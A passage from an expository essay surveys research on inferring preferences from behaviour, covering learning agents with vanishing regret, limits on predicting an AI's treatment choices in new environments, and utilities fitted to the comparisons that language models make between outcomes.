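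An assistant trained with these estimates learned to give no help to users with good memories. It gave moderately forgetful users more reminders of what they had seen, and told those with θ of 0.9 or more which way to go, because they would have forgotten a reminder immediately. The estimates are useful because the right kind of help depends on the kind of mistake. But every user was simulated with exactly the model the observer assumed, and the task fixed what the user wanted. If a real user walked back to the first room because she liked it there, the method would attribute this to forgetfulness.

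### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with practice. When Ana moves to a new city, she tries several routes to work before she settles on one, and an assistant that assumes her early choices reflect her preferences will misread them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who improves over time, when the observer sees the person's actions but not the rewards they receive.

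A weaker assumption is that the agent's average regret vanishes. If f(T) is a limit on the total reward she has lost after T choices, compared with always taking the best option, then f(T)/T approaches 0. With a limit of 2√T, she loses at most 0.2 per choice over the first 100 choices and at most 0.02 per choice over the first 10,000. The observer can then find the best option simply by recommending whatever she chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most 1 + f(T) in total, because after the first step it repeats her choices one step late. When there are several situations, the observer copies her last choice in each, and the limit becomes the number of situations plus f(T).

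The observer cannot learn the rest of her reward function this way. Suppose she takes the train every day from the start. She has no regret if the train is worth 1 and every other option 0, and none if all the options are equally good. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so any estimate must be far from at least one of these reward functions, however long the observer watches. This matters when a strike stops the trains and the assistant has to pick the second-best option.

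The stronger assumption is that she follows the Boltzmann rule with a known β, using her estimates of the rewards, and that these estimates approach the true values. The observer can then estimate the gaps between rewards from how often she chooses each option. If she has taken the train 70 times, the plane 20 times and the coach 10 times, and β = 1, the estimated gap between train and plane is log(70/20), or 1.25, and the gap between plane and coach is log(20/10), or 0.69. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method vanishes if her total error grows slowly enough and she doesn't choose any option too rarely. If her total error grows like √T, the observer's grows like √(T log T). They conjecture guarantees for two other measures of error.

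An agent whose slips never stop reveals more than one that settles on the best option, because each slip gives information about how the inferior options compare. This holds only if the observer knows the rule behind the slips, which is a demanding condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the Boltzmann rule describes bounded rationality poorly, because a person who followed it perfectly would have to know the value of every option. Neither assumption covers a lasting error such as the forgotten transfer, since Ana would go on losing 1 on most journeys and her average regret would not vanish.

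### Predicting choices in a new environment

Even if an observer knows an agent's utility function, and the agent maximizes it without error, the observer may be unable to predict the agent's behaviour in a new environment, because that behaviour also depends on the agent's beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI system has some causal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where observers watched the system. They ask which decisions observers can then rule out in other environments.

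In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is good in 40 percent of patients. Hospitals now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives everybody good blood pressure. Two causal models agree about everything that happened in training but disagree about the new patients:

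| Share of patients who recover | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| With the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| With the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The AI will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second, and nothing in its past behaviour shows which one it has learned.

Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when behaviour is informative. Patients who had good blood pressure anyway show what each treatment does under the new conditions. For all others, the observer has to allow for the possibility that the better-looking treatment always fails and the other always works. If the observer knows nothing else about the patients and the treatment does not affect blood pressure, B rules out A only if

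P_B(good pressure and recovery) > P_A(good pressure and recovery) + P(poor pressure)

This can happen only if more than half of the patients already had good blood pressure. If 90 percent did, and the probability of both having good pressure and recovering were 0.8 under B and 0.1 under A, B would beat A by at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the AI would certainly choose B.

Observing the AI in several environments tightens these limits. If the AI learns that something has changed and the observers do not know what it thinks the change is, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. The limits also widen when the AI pursues a proxy instead of the utility that the observers measured. In the original example, the advantage that the AI assigns to B over A is at least −0.4. If the observers know only that the AI counts at least 90 percent of real recoveries as successes, this lower limit drops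 to −0.64. If they know of no link between the proxy and recovery, it drops to −1, which gives them no information.

### Measured preferences of language models

The first section described how Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to the answers of language models. That method also assumes a planner. Each time a model compares outcomes x and y, it supposedly draws a utility for each from a normal distribution and picks the larger, so that

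P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance for each outcome, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. If x has mean 1, the other outcome has mean 0, and both variances are 0.5, the probability of choosing x is 84 percent.

Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, using an algorithm to choose the pairs of outcomes whose answers would be most informative. Larger models answered more decisively. The largest models had preference cycles less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a model that chooses at random. A good fit of this kind is a real finding because, with 500 outcomes, 1,000 fitted numbers summarize the answers to all 124,750 pairs.

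However, the fit depends on how the researchers treat the order of the options. They combined the counts from both orders, so a model that always answers "A" appears to choose each outcome half the time, and the method assigns both outcomes the same utility. Real indifference or a preferential gap could produce the same result. Reporting the two orders separately would reveal the habit of answering "A". Letting the model decline to choose, and then slightly improving one of the options, would help distinguish indifference from a gap.

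In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences language models expressed in surveys of cultural values varied considerably with how the questions were presented. This suggests that a utility function fitted in one format may not predict answers in another. It does not refute the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found, because the study concerned cultural values and they measured cycles within one format.

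Even if a fit held under every change of format, it would not determine the planner. The model might want the outcomes it ranks highly, or it might have learned which answers people expect from a helpful assistant and give those without any tendency to bring the outcomes about. Both explanations fit the same answers, and the second resembles the pair in which Ana is rewarded for doing whatever she does. One way to distinguish them is to give the model tasks in which its choices have consequences, and check whether it gives up something else it was pursuing to get the outcomes it ranked highly. The result about the two treatments also applies to behaviour in this test, so a model with exactly the measured utilities could still act unexpectedly in a new setting because of what it believes about that setting.

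Unlike an assistant that watches Ana, developers can record a model's internal activity, change it and run the same choice again. If changing what seems to be the stored value of an outcome changed the model's choices in many different tasks, that would be the kind of evidence that separated the two poker players.
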